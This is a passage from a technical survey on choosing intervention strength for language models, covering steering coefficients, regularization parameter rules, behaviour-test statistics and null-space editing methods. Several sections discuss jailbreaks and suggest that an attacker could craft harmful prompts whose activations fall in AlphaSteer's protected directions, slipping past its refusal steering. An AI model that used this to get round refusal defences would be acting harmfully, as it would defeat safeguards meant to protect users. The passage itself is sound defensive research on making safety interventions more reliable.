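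The theorem assumes that λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is above 1, the formula can break down if the variances differ. For example, if the reference model has a variance of 1 and the aligned model has a variance of 2, the mixture's variance is 1/(1 − λ/2), which is infinite at λ = 2. If the variances are equal, the mixture's variance stays finite, but image quality can still deteriorate when λ is above 1, as it would in a model trained with too little regularization.

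In 15 comparisons with models trained at other values of β, the approximation's average error in PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, was 0.00036, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. The approximation looks good enough to narrow down the choice of β, but it may not distinguish between two models of nearly equal quality.

### Strengthening a fixed steering vector

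A steering coefficient α resembles the mixing weight λ. Where the linear approximation holds, the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with α. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same linear relationship for whole concepts, assuming that each concept has its own direction and that these directions are nearly perpendicular.

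As ridge regularization weakens, the solution changes direction, because components along weaker directions gradually come in. In the earlier flattery example, the spurious push towards formality grows from 0.0001 times the flattery push under heavy regularization to the same size as the flattery push with no regularization. A steering coefficient instead multiplies both pushes equally, so changing it can't filter noise out of v.

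Even when log-odds are linear in α, probabilities can be curved. The log of each token's probability is concave in α, so the probability can rise and then fall, but not the reverse. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves further results for a simplified model with linear logits, perfect training and tokens that each belong to one concept. In this model, most tokens' probabilities have a single peak, which comes later for tokens of the target concept. Only the tokens that steering favours most keep rising in probability. The target concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, and the model's average prediction error grows roughly as α² when α is near zero.

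Tests on eleven language models mostly matched these shapes. In some cases the concept became less frequent again because punctuation marks had become the most likely tokens. At large α, prediction error levelled off, which violates the assumption of linear logits. This happens because transformers normalize their activations before computing the logits, so once αv is much larger than the original activation, the output depends almost entirely on v rather than on the prompt.

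Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar pattern for steering vectors and for two kinds of trained weight change. They measured the log-odds between an answer that showed the target trait and a matched answer that did not. The log-odds changed linearly at low strength, then flattened out. The combined probability of the two answers, which they call "utility", was highest near zero strength and fell in either direction. They attribute this to activations leaving the region that the later layers can interpret. That may be right, but utility would also fall if the model moved to a third answer that was just as good.

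### When more steering gives less of the behaviour

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and impressions of public figures. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. Expression of the trait typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient, then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of traits, mostly to do with formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

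An inverted U can appear even if the model's preference for the trait keeps rising, because an answer must be coherent to show the trait. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Share of these showing the trait | All answers showing the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | 60% | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | 10% | 98% | 10% |

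The assumption that there are only two outcomes, wanted and unwanted, fails here. Incoherent text is a third, and steering may favour it even more than the wanted answer. If it does, the probability of the wanted answer rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, like that of most tokens in the simplified model, even with perfectly linear logits. An inverted U is therefore not enough to show that the linear approximation has failed.

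Bas and Novak also found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients. This fits the point about noise, since a larger coefficient magnifies any sampling error in the vector. Their results on which behaviours steer best are harder to interpret. In one analysis, personality traits peaked lower and faded earlier than personas such as pirates, but in another, traits scored an average of 90.8 out of 100, compared with 67.1 for personas.

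### Three shapes in one model

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as an agent that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. For each of five traits, Yap trained a linear probe on sparse autoencoder features and converted it into a steering vector. The main tests used multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 on 50 scenarios.

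Autonomy rose and then fell as the multiplier increased. At a multiplier of 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, while other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect was about the same at 3, but above 5 the model stopped using tools. The vector for deference worked over a narrower range of multipliers.

Eagerness to use tools changed abruptly. The model made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios without steering, 58% at a multiplier of 2, and 26% at a multiplier of 3. Yap describes this as a phase transition through a period of unstable formatting. With so few multipliers tested, a steep but continuous change would look the same.

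If log-odds change linearly with steering strength, the probability of a single response cannot fall and then rise, but the total probability of several different responses can. Without steering, 78% of the tool calls were questions to the user. At a multiplier of 3, 88% were web searches. The dip in tool use could therefore have occurred because questions became less common before searches became frequent, in which case it was wrong to treat "tool use" as one behaviour. The linear approximation is also doubtful here, since the steering perturbation was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations.

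Steering for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed the model's usual behaviour, without producing the intended one. The probe for risk calibration was about as accurate as the one for tool use (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), and both used the same layer and autoencoder, yet only the tool-use vector made the model act more. Risk calibration violates the assumption that a direction which predicts a trait also causes it. Increasing the coefficient doesn't help because the vector still points in the wrong direction.

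### The same coefficient in another setting

A response curve measured in one setting may not hold in another. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered six models to refuse or to stop refusing, in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents. For each curve, Pinto estimated the midpoint, the strength that gives half the full effect. Gemma-3-12B's midpoint as an agent was 62% of its midpoint in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B's was about 21% higher than in chat. These shifts violate the assumption that one response curve, or one J, applies to every prompt.

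Comparing an agent with a chat model at a single strength can mislead. Steering Llama had 0.07 times as much effect when it acted as an agent as it did in chat at one strength, and 1.11 times as much at another. Fitting an S-shaped curve can also mislead. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B to refuse as an agent, the response reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted midpoint fell on the downward slope, which made the agent look much harder to steer than the chat model. The strength at which the response first reached one half suggested that the agent was easier to steer.

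Coefficients also have no common scale across models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports curves for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. In Gemma, vectors based on critical personas began to differ from random vectors at a coefficient of 1,000 and differed most at 2,000. In Qwen, the response was much steeper, and some settings had already degraded at 500. The curves omit these degraded settings, so they may look more orderly than the model's full response.

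Even within one answer, tokens may need pushes of different sizes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed push with a method that reflects activations on the wrong side of a boundary, such as the one between honest and dishonest activations, to the other side. Suppose the boundary is at 0, negative values are dishonest, and three tokens have activations at −3, −0.1 and 2. A fixed push of 3 moves them to 0, 2.9 and 5. Reflection puts them at 3, 0.1 and 2, so it makes a large change only when an activation is far on the wrong side.

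Both methods substantially restored honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B when system prompts told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. The fixed push damaged general abilities more than the other method did and caused more repetition in long conversations. In Llama's later layers, it also severely reduced coherence at high coefficients.

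## How should the strength be chosen?

Every point on a regularization path is a possible intervention, and a team has to pick one. Researchers in inverse problems have several rules for choosing, which differ mainly in whether they need an estimate of the error in the data.

### Rules that use the noise level

If the noise in the data b has length δ, even the true solution has a misfit ‖Ax − b‖ of δ, and a much closer fit would partly reproduce the noise. Under Morozov's discrepancy principle, the user lowers λ step by step and stops as soon as the misfit is at most τδ, where τ is slightly above 1. If ‖b‖ is at most τδ, then "the best reconstruction is no reconstruction", as Clason puts it, and the answer is x = 0.

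In the earlier flattery example, the measured data were off by 0.01, so δ = 0.01. With τ = 1.1, the misfit reaches the limit of 0.011 at λ ≈ 0.005. The intervention then produces 99.5% of the wanted reduction in flattery, with a spurious push towards formality of about 0.02. Lowering the misfit to 0.005 would require λ ≈ 0.0001, which would add only half a percentage point to the reduction in flattery but increase the spurious push to 0.5.

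With Tikhonov regularization, the discrepancy principle makes λ smaller than ideal when the solution is very regular. The bias in the misfit is then proportional to λ, so the principle makes λ roughly proportional to δ. The noise error, δ/√λ, is therefore proportional to √δ, whereas the best choice of λ gives an error bound proportional to δ^(2/3). A hundredfold reduction in noise would lower the error bound 10-fold instead of 22-fold. *Regularisation and Parameter Choice Rules for Composite Linear Inverse Problems* (Brandt and Horn, 2026) shows more generally that the principle's guarantee stops one step of regularity short of the filter's own limit. Truncation and Landweber iteration have no such limit.

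Lepskii's balancing principle avoids this problem, according to *Characterizations of Variational Source Conditions, Converse Results, and Maxisets of Spectral Regularization* (Hohage and Weidling, 2016). It compares solutions with each other instead of with the data. If two solutions differ by more than noise could explain, the more heavily regularized one must be biased. The user therefore picks the most heavily regularized solution whose difference from each less regularized one is at most a set multiple of that less regularized solution's noise error. *Adaptive minimax optimality in statistical inverse problems via SOLIT* (Li and Werner, 2023) gives the usual multiple as 4κ, where κ is a tuning constant of at least 1.

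Suppose four values of λ, from largest to smallest, give pushes of 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.30, with noise errors of 0.01, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.40. With a multiple of 4, the first push fails because it differs from the second by 0.40, which is over the limit of 0.12 (4 × 0.03). The second push passes because it differs from the third by 0.05 (limit 0.40) and from the fourth by 0.40 (limit 1.60), so the team uses 0.90. Li and Werner propose a variant that sets a separate limit for each pair of solutions, which removes the need to tune κ, but like the original it still requires the noise level.

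### Rules that do without it

The L-curve plots the length of the solution against its misfit, both on logarithmic scales. When λ is large, lowering it improves the fit and barely lengthens the solution, but once λ is small, lowering it further lengthens the solution quickly and barely improves the fit. The curve therefore often resembles a letter L, and the λ at its corner is often a good choice. One can locate the corner by minimizing the product of length and misfit or by finding the point of greatest curvature. The related quasi-optimality rule picks the λ at which the solution changes least from one candidate λ to the next.

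These rules can fail in finite systems, which include neural networks. *Q-curve and area rules for choosing heuristic parameter in Tikhonov regularization* (2018) reports that they often select the smallest candidate λ when that candidate is below the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Quasi-optimality does this because, once λ is far below every squared singular value, the solution has nearly reached the direct inverse and stops changing, however much noise it contains.

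Cross-validation sets aside part of the data, computes a solution from the rest for each λ, and keeps the λ that best predicts the part set aside. Fitting the noise in one part doesn't help predict the other, so this method penalizes overfitting without needing an estimate of δ. But it controls the prediction risk, not the direct risk.

The best score in a sweep is also partly luck, so the team needs fresh data to measure how well the chosen setting works. *Playing Devil's Advocate* split its questions into halves for tuning and testing, repeated the tuning on five random splits, and kept the coefficient that came out best most often. Because the splits differed, 12% to 15% of the test questions had also been used in tuning. The best coefficient was the one that moved sycophancy furthest from the average for random vectors, regardless of whether the model's answers had degraded. The procedure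 therefore guards against an inflated estimate of strength but does not account for selectivity.

### Bakushinskii's result

In 1985, Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that if a problem is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense, no rule based on the data alone can guarantee convergence to the true solution as the noise shrinks to zero. Such a rule would assign a single solution to each possible b. If b is free of noise, this must be the exact solution for b. But b could also be a noisy version of some nearby b′, so the solution assigned to b must approach the exact solution for b′ as b approaches b′. The exact solution would then depend continuously on the data, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is ill-posed.

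Rules of this kind are still popular, and Brandt and Horn note that the L-curve performs well in practice. Clason gives two reasons. First, the theorem doesn't cover problems with finitely many unknowns, although any guarantee for such problems must depend on the number of unknowns. Second, the worst case requires noise that looks like the effect of a real solution. In deblurring, such noise would be as smooth as a blurred photograph. Random noise is much rougher, so the data contain clues to its size. *Convergence of Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Convex Tikhonov Regularisation* (2019) explains that convergence proofs for these rules make a similar assumption about the noise. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) shows that the theorem doesn't generally hold for random noise.

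Safety teams may face the harder kind of error. If a classifier mistakes politeness for flattery, the error in the wanted change looks just like a real request to reduce politeness. The model can easily become less polite, so neither the L-curve nor cross-validation with the same classifier would reveal the mistake. Someone would have to check the classifier's labels to find it.

Random error is easier to handle. In *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018) average n independent measurements, estimate the error of the average from the spread of the measurements, and use this estimate in the discrepancy principle. As n grows, the solution converges in probability to the true one, whatever the noise distribution. With small probability, the measurements fall too close together, which makes the estimated error, and therefore λ, far too small. In one constructed example,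 these rare failures are large enough to keep the average squared error from shrinking, even though the typical error does shrink. Harrach and colleagues suggest an emergency stop that prevents λ from falling much below 1/n.

### What a behaviour test can justify

Suppose a team tests increasing strengths of an intervention on 300 prompts each, and at some strength the model doesn't fail once. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A true rate of 0.5% would produce no failures 22% of the time, and a rate of 0.01% would do so 97% of the time, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two rates.

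A stronger push might reduce the true failure rate further, but this test can't show this, because no result is better than zero failures. A stronger push may well also cause more collateral change. By the logic of the discrepancy principle, the team should use the weakest strength that passes. If a 1% failure rate is too high, the team needs a larger test before it has grounds to push harder. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

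Grading errors also limit how few flagged answers a team should aim for. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, even a perfect intervention would leave about six flagged answers in 300. A team that kept strengthening the intervention until none remained would be fitting it to the classifier's mistakes.

The 1% bound also assumes that the team chose the strength before the test. Suppose ten settings all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the team tests each on 300 new prompts. The chance that at least one has no failures is about 40%. The team should therefore test its chosen setting again on new prompts.

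*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a policy that searches for the smallest sufficient steering strength on each prompt. The model chooses between two answers, A and B, and the policy steers only when a classifier detects a question about shutdown. It allows the combined probability of the two answers to fall by at most 0.02. The researchers compared 160 configurations on training data, broke ties in favour of fewer unintended changes and weaker steering, and fixed their choice before the validation and held-out tests. Choosing the strength separately for each prompt makes sense because Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context.

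### Rare and adversarial inputs

The 1% bound applies to an average over the kinds of prompts in the test. Suppose 0.1% of requests use an unusual format, and the intervention fails on all of them. A random sample of 300 prompts would contain none of them 74% of the time. The team could find the problem by testing 300 prompts in that format, but only if it knew to test that format.

An adversary makes the average even less relevant, because they can search for failures after the team has fixed the strength. If one prompt in 10,000 gets through, a user who tries 30,000 independent prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Someone who learns from each failed attempt may need far fewer. The classical theory handles such cases with a bound δ that holds for every possible error, but the team can't get such a bound from a random sample of prompts.

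A team may want to use a stronger intervention as a safety margin against inputs it hasn't tested. This could be reasonable, but finding no failures on ordinary prompts doesn't show how large the margin should be, or even whether a stronger intervention would help. Adversarial testing at several strengths would be better evidence, since some of those tests would probably produce failures to compare.

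### Penalties and constraints

A team can express the trade-off between strength and selectivity in two ways, using F for the remaining failure rate and C for the collateral change. The penalty form minimizes F + ρC for a fixed ρ. The constraint form minimizes F while keeping C within a limit ε. If the frontier is convex, as in the earlier forget-and-retain example, both forms can reach every point on it. In that example, ρ = 1 and ε = 1.23 give the same update.

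The two forms can differ when the frontier isn't convex. Suppose an intervention has only three settings.

| Setting | Failures | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 20% | 0 points |
| Medium | 12% | 2 points |
| Strong | 2% | 4 points |

With a budget of 3 points, the medium setting is best, but it is not optimal under the penalty form for any value of the penalty weight ρ. Medium beats off only if ρ is below 4 and beats strong only if ρ is above 5, so as ρ rises, the optimal setting changes directly from strong to off.

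*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the continuous example of minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, with x between 0 and π/2. The solution is π/6. But the penalized objective cos x + c sin x always has its minimum at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by an unnecessarily wide margin.

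Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many training runs. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of 70%. They also tried a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty during training while the constraint is violated and lowers it when the constraint is more than satisfied. This method hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest penalized solution that met the constraint. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good coefficient. The Lagrangian method also needs tuning, and its simplest version fails to converge on the cosine example.

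Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a constraint makes the safety standard easier to check. Anyone can see if a team raises its limit on unsafe answers from 0% to 1%, while a smaller penalty coefficient may look like routine tuning. This argument seems right for non-negotiable requirements. For softer preferences, they accept that a penalty may be the better choice.

The constraint form is easy to use with a fixed steering vector because the team can measure behaviour and capabilities at several strengths without retraining the model, then choose the most effective strength within the budget. But a strength that meets the budget on one set of questions may exceed it on another.

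### The behaviour-capability frontier

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how often this happens. The study covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, and cooperating with other AI systems. Steering each model towards and away from each behaviour gave 56 cases.

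Raj computed difference-of-means vectors from one set of two-choice questions and used a second set to choose the layer where steering had the most effect. Raj then chose, from a grid between −2 and 2, the coefficient that had the largest effect on behaviour without lowering accuracy by more than a set limit (1, 3 or 5 percentage points) on any of three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). To be cautious, Raj compared the limit with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, rather than with the average change. If no coefficient was both useful and within the limit, Raj left the model unsteered.

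Raj then kept the layers and coefficients fixed and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and all three benchmarks stayed within the allowed limits.

| Budget | Cases with steering | Behaviour confirmed | Capabilities confirmed | Survived both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
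| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | not given | not given | 43 (76.8%) |

The survival rates exclude cases without steering. Across all 56 cases, the share with usable settings rises from 16% at 1 point to 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5 points.

The effects on behaviour carried over well from the validation questions to the test questions. Across the 109 distinct settings, gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. Steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points in validation and 12.4 in the test. Most of the failures at the 1-point budget came from the capability benchmarks.

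However, the benchmarks may be too small to check a budget of 1 point. Suppose steering corrects 2% of 1,500 answers and makes another 2% wrong. The average change is zero, but the lower end of its confidence interval is about −1 point, so the setting would fail roughly half the time on that benchmark alone. Raj warns that low survival at this budget may reflect wide confidence intervals as well as real damage. As with the 300 prompts, a stricter requirement is useful only if the test is large enough to check it.

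### Controls and effects on other behaviours

Raj compared each steering vector with three sets of 20 control vectors. The first set had random directions and the same length as the steering vector. The second came from the same examples with the labels randomly swapped. The third also had random directions, but Raj scaled these vectors to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the steering vector.

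All three sets of controls had average effects near zero. This is weak evidence, because a random vector is as likely as its opposite and their effects roughly cancel. Comparing each steering vector with the strongest controls is more informative. The steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length controls in 96% of settings, of the KL-matched controls in 84%, and of the label-swapped controls in 72.5%. So the learned direction usually mattered, but in more than a quarter of settings it didn't clearly stand out from the label-swapped controls.

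A separate experiment tested whether the angle between two steering vectors predicts how steering one behaviour affects another. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between the vectors had a rank correlation of 0.290 with the effect on the second behaviour. The rank correlation between their absolute values was only 0.042. The cosine therefore weakly predicts the direction of a side effect and barely predicts its size.

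These cross-effects peaked about 42% of the way through the models, where they were at least twice as large as at any other depth tested. In three of the four models, most of the chosen layers were at or near this depth. Raj chose layers only by their effect on the target behaviour, so the procedure may have favoured layers where steering also affects other behaviours most.

### Damage outside the protected tests

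Steering that stayed within budget on the three benchmarks still reduced other abilities. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than the individual results. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, rose by 6.63% on average and tended to rise more under stronger steering.

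The effects on behaviour were also less dependable in new settings. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other topic. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median vector kept 46.5% of its effect on the other one.

Another AI model rated the free-form answers from 0 to 4 for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 when Raj steered in either direction. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. These averages exclude some of the most obvious failures, 12 of the 288 prompts on which a steered Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens.

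## Can an intervention be confined to directions the model does not otherwise use?

In the forget-and-retain problem, suppression would cause no collateral change if the forget set used only directions that the retain set did not. Null-space methods look for directions the retain set does not use and confine the intervention to them. The null space here is the set of directions perpendicular to every protected activation, not the null space of J.

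### From a penalty to a projection

Most of these methods start from MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced for inserting thousands of facts into a model at once. MEMIT edits a weight matrix W in a feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. It calls an input k a key and the output Wk its value. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys for the new facts, V₁ the values they should retrieve, and K₀ a sample of keys from ordinary text, scaled so that sums over its columns are averages. MEMIT chooses the update Δ that minimizes

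‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The second term plays the role of the retain-set penalty in the forget-and-retain problem, with ordinary text as the retain set. If R = V₁ − WK₁ is the requested change and C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λC)⁻¹

For a single key k, this update delivers the fraction γ/(γ + λ) of the requested change, where γ = kᵀC⁻¹k is large when k points in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. This filter factor has the same form as before. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT sets λ to 15,000 and estimates C from 100,000 text samples. The average γ over ordinary keys equals the number of key dimensions, which is 16,384 in GPT-J, and a key with that γ would get about 52% of the requested change from one update. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. As *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, editing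 one layer shifts the activations of all later ones, so the method recomputes the keys and the remaining change after each layer.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the null space of the protected keys, so that PK₀ = 0. If the update has the form ΔP, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

whatever Δ is. The layer's outputs on the protected keys don't change at all, however many edits of this form the team adds up. The same holds for any input that is a combination of protected keys. The penalty on K₀ is now always zero, so AlphaEdit drops it and keeps only a small penalty on length, with weight λ₂ = 10.

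For a single key k, AlphaEdit delivers the fraction ‖Pk‖²/(‖Pk‖² + λ₂) of the requested change. Suppose λ₂ = 10 and the protected keys use only the first two of three directions. The key (3, 0, 4) has a free component of 4, so the edit delivers 16/26, or 62%, of the change. The key (4.9, 0, 1) is about as long, but its free component is only 1, so the edit delivers 9%. A team could compensate by requesting a larger change, but this would require a longer update. Fitting a requested change r exactly takes an update of length ‖r‖/‖Pk‖, so for the same r, the second key needs an update four times as long as the first key does.

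### Refusal without over-refusal

A fixed refusal vector pushes every prompt towards refusal, including harmless ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, made the push depend on the prompt by replacing the activation h with

h + αMPh

where α is the steering strength. P removes the directions that a sample of benign prompts uses. The matrix M, fitted by regularized least squares, turns what remains of each harmful activation into the refusal vector. On a benign prompt Ph is close to zero, so the push nearly vanishes.

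They tested this against seven jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. The utility score in the table averages four tests covering mathematics, response quality, and willingness to answer safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Attacks stopped: unsteered | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
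| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 100% | 92% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer is far more selective than the fixed vector and nearly as strong. Most of the lost strength on Llama came from attacks written in cipher, of which it stopped 63%. All three models answered fewer safe but dangerous-sounding questions, a drop of 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. We would expect errors on these questions because they probably resemble harmful ones more than the rest of the benign sample does.

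An attacker could also exploit this construction with a harmful prompt whose activation lies mostly in the protected directions, since AlphaSteer would barely steer it. The seven attacks are standard ones that predate AlphaSteer, so they don't test how well it would resist someone searching for such prompts.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, applied the same idea to models that take images as well as text. Under the strongest image attack on MiniGPT-4, 7.3% of jailbreaks succeeded against their method, NullSteer, compared with 9.1% against the best competing method, a difference of about two prompts in a test set of 110. NullSteer also adds a term meant to counteract the effect of adversarial image tokens, but the printed formula moves activations towards that effect.

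### Real models have almost no exact null space

A direction is completely free only if C has an eigenvalue of exactly zero along it. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that C typically has full rank, in which case only the zero vector is perpendicular to every protected key. MEMIT depends on nearly the same property, because its formula requires an invertible matrix. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) calculates that, when editing one fact at a time, MEMIT needs at least d − 1 independent protected keys in a d-dimensional space, which leaves at most one free direction.

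In practice, AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below a threshold such as 0.02 as zero, and AlphaSteer does the same for a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues. The projector P therefore keeps directions that the protected activations use a little, so every edit slightly changes the protected outputs. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the projector is computed from a finite sample of keys, so a direction unused in the sample may matter for keys outside it.

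Liu, Liu and Li measured leakage as the length of the total change in the layer's outputs on K₀. They made 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B using CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout and often exceeded MEMIT's.

The two formulas suggest why a projection can leak more than a penalty. For a push of unit length along a direction with eigenvalue c, MEMIT's penalty is 15,000c when λ = 15,000. AlphaEdit blocks the push if c is above 0.02, and otherwise applies a penalty of 10, which depends only on the push's length. At c = 0.019, the penalties are 285 for MEMIT and 10 for AlphaEdit. If both methods scale C in the same way, AlphaEdit penalizes the push less than MEMIT does for every c between about 0.0007 and 0.02. Directions in that range still carry some protected activation, so pushes along them leak.

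### How small leaks add up

Suppose each of T edits causes a leak of length ε, and the average cosine between the leaks of different edits is ρ. Expanding the squared length of their sum gives T terms of size ε² and T(T − 1) cross terms that average ρε², so the total leak has length

ε√(T + T(T − 1)ρ)

If the leaks are independent and have no preferred direction, the cross terms average to zero and the total grows as √T. If they all point the same way, it grows as T.

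| Average cosine | 2,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45ε | 100ε |
| 0.01 | 205ε | 1,005ε |
| 1 | 2,000ε | 10,000ε |

The leaks from different edits are unlikely to align perfectly, but an average cosine of only 0.01 between them makes their total more than four times as large after 2,000 edits as it would be if they were independent, and ten times as large after 10,000. A single edit could therefore pass tests for side effects even if the whole sequence ruins the model.

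Edits overlap more when their keys are similar. Liu, Liu and Li normally take the key from the token that names the subject of the fact, which differs from edit to edit. When they instead took it from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", only 26% of edits to Llama-3-8B worked after 300 edits, compared with 80% for subject tokens. This could be a problem for safety edits, because patching the same bad behaviour many times may produce much more similar keys than editing unrelated facts does.

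One remedy is to add the keys of past edits to the penalty, so that each new edit avoids disturbing them. With this change and subject-token keys, 96% of edits to Llama still worked after 2,000 had been made, compared with none without the change. Making the updates smaller was less effective. Doubling λ, adding random keys to the penalty, or deleting the smallest entries of each update reduced the total weight change somewhat but noticeably harmed the edits.

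### Restoring the soft penalty

BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to K₀, which penalizes pushes along directions just below the threshold. The penalty and the projection also protect the keys of past edits. Recomputing the projection P takes a lot of computation, so BetaEdit does it only once every 1,000 edits.

The table shows the percentage of edits that worked after 10,000 single edits on CounterFact and on ZsRE, a benchmark of factual questions. An edit counts as working if the new answer is the model's most likely one. All three methods penalize changes to past edits.

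| Model | CounterFact: MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit | ZsRE: MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 78.5 | 90.0 | 0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 0 | 88.3 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 0 | 73.2 | 93.2 | 0 | 96.6 |

BetaEdit was the only one of the three that didn't collapse on any model. Removing the restored penalty reduced Llama's and Qwen's scores to zero on both benchmarks within 5,000 edits, but made little difference on GPT-J. The penalty's weight also couldn't be too low or too high. On Llama, weights of 0 and 10 led to collapse, while 10,000 preserved other facts well but made the edits less effective.

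The edits still affected unrelated facts. On CounterFact, the share of these that Llama got right fell from 21.8% to 10.2%, and Qwen's fell from 14.0% to 3.8%. Broad knowledge held up better, with Llama scoring 57.4% on MMLU after 10,000 edits, compared with 60.1% after 300 edits that also protected earlier ones. GPT-J's MMLU scores of about 24% are not informative, because guessing among the four options would do about as well.

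### Rival explanations of collapse

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, blame AlphaEdit's fixed projector, P. AlphaEdit computes P once, from the original model's keys, so P doesn't exclude the directions that later edits use. EvoEdit removes the directions of each new batch of keys from the free space before making the next edit. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, they retested the first 100. Accuracy on these had fallen by 53% under AlphaEdit and 2% under EvoEdit.

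EvoEdit also reports that the free component of past keys, ‖PKₚ‖, grows steadily under AlphaEdit, which it calls null-space drift. But this quantity sums over all past keys, so it would grow even if every edit were alike. The loss of early edits is better evidence. EvoEdit's guarantee also weakens over time, because its bound on the projector's error adds a term for each edit. Once the sum reaches 1, the bound is uninformative, because two projectors can never differ by more than 1. The free space may also run out, since Llama-3-8B has 14,336 key dimensions in each layer and EvoEdit can use up one for each edit with an independent key.

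Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the damage to the dominant singular directions of W itself. Rebuilding Llama-3-8B's feed-forward matrices from the components with the largest singular values, up to 5% of the total, recovered about 63% of its performance on language tasks. Random perturbations of equal length sharply reduced performance when added to the dominant directions but had little effect when added to the weakest ones.

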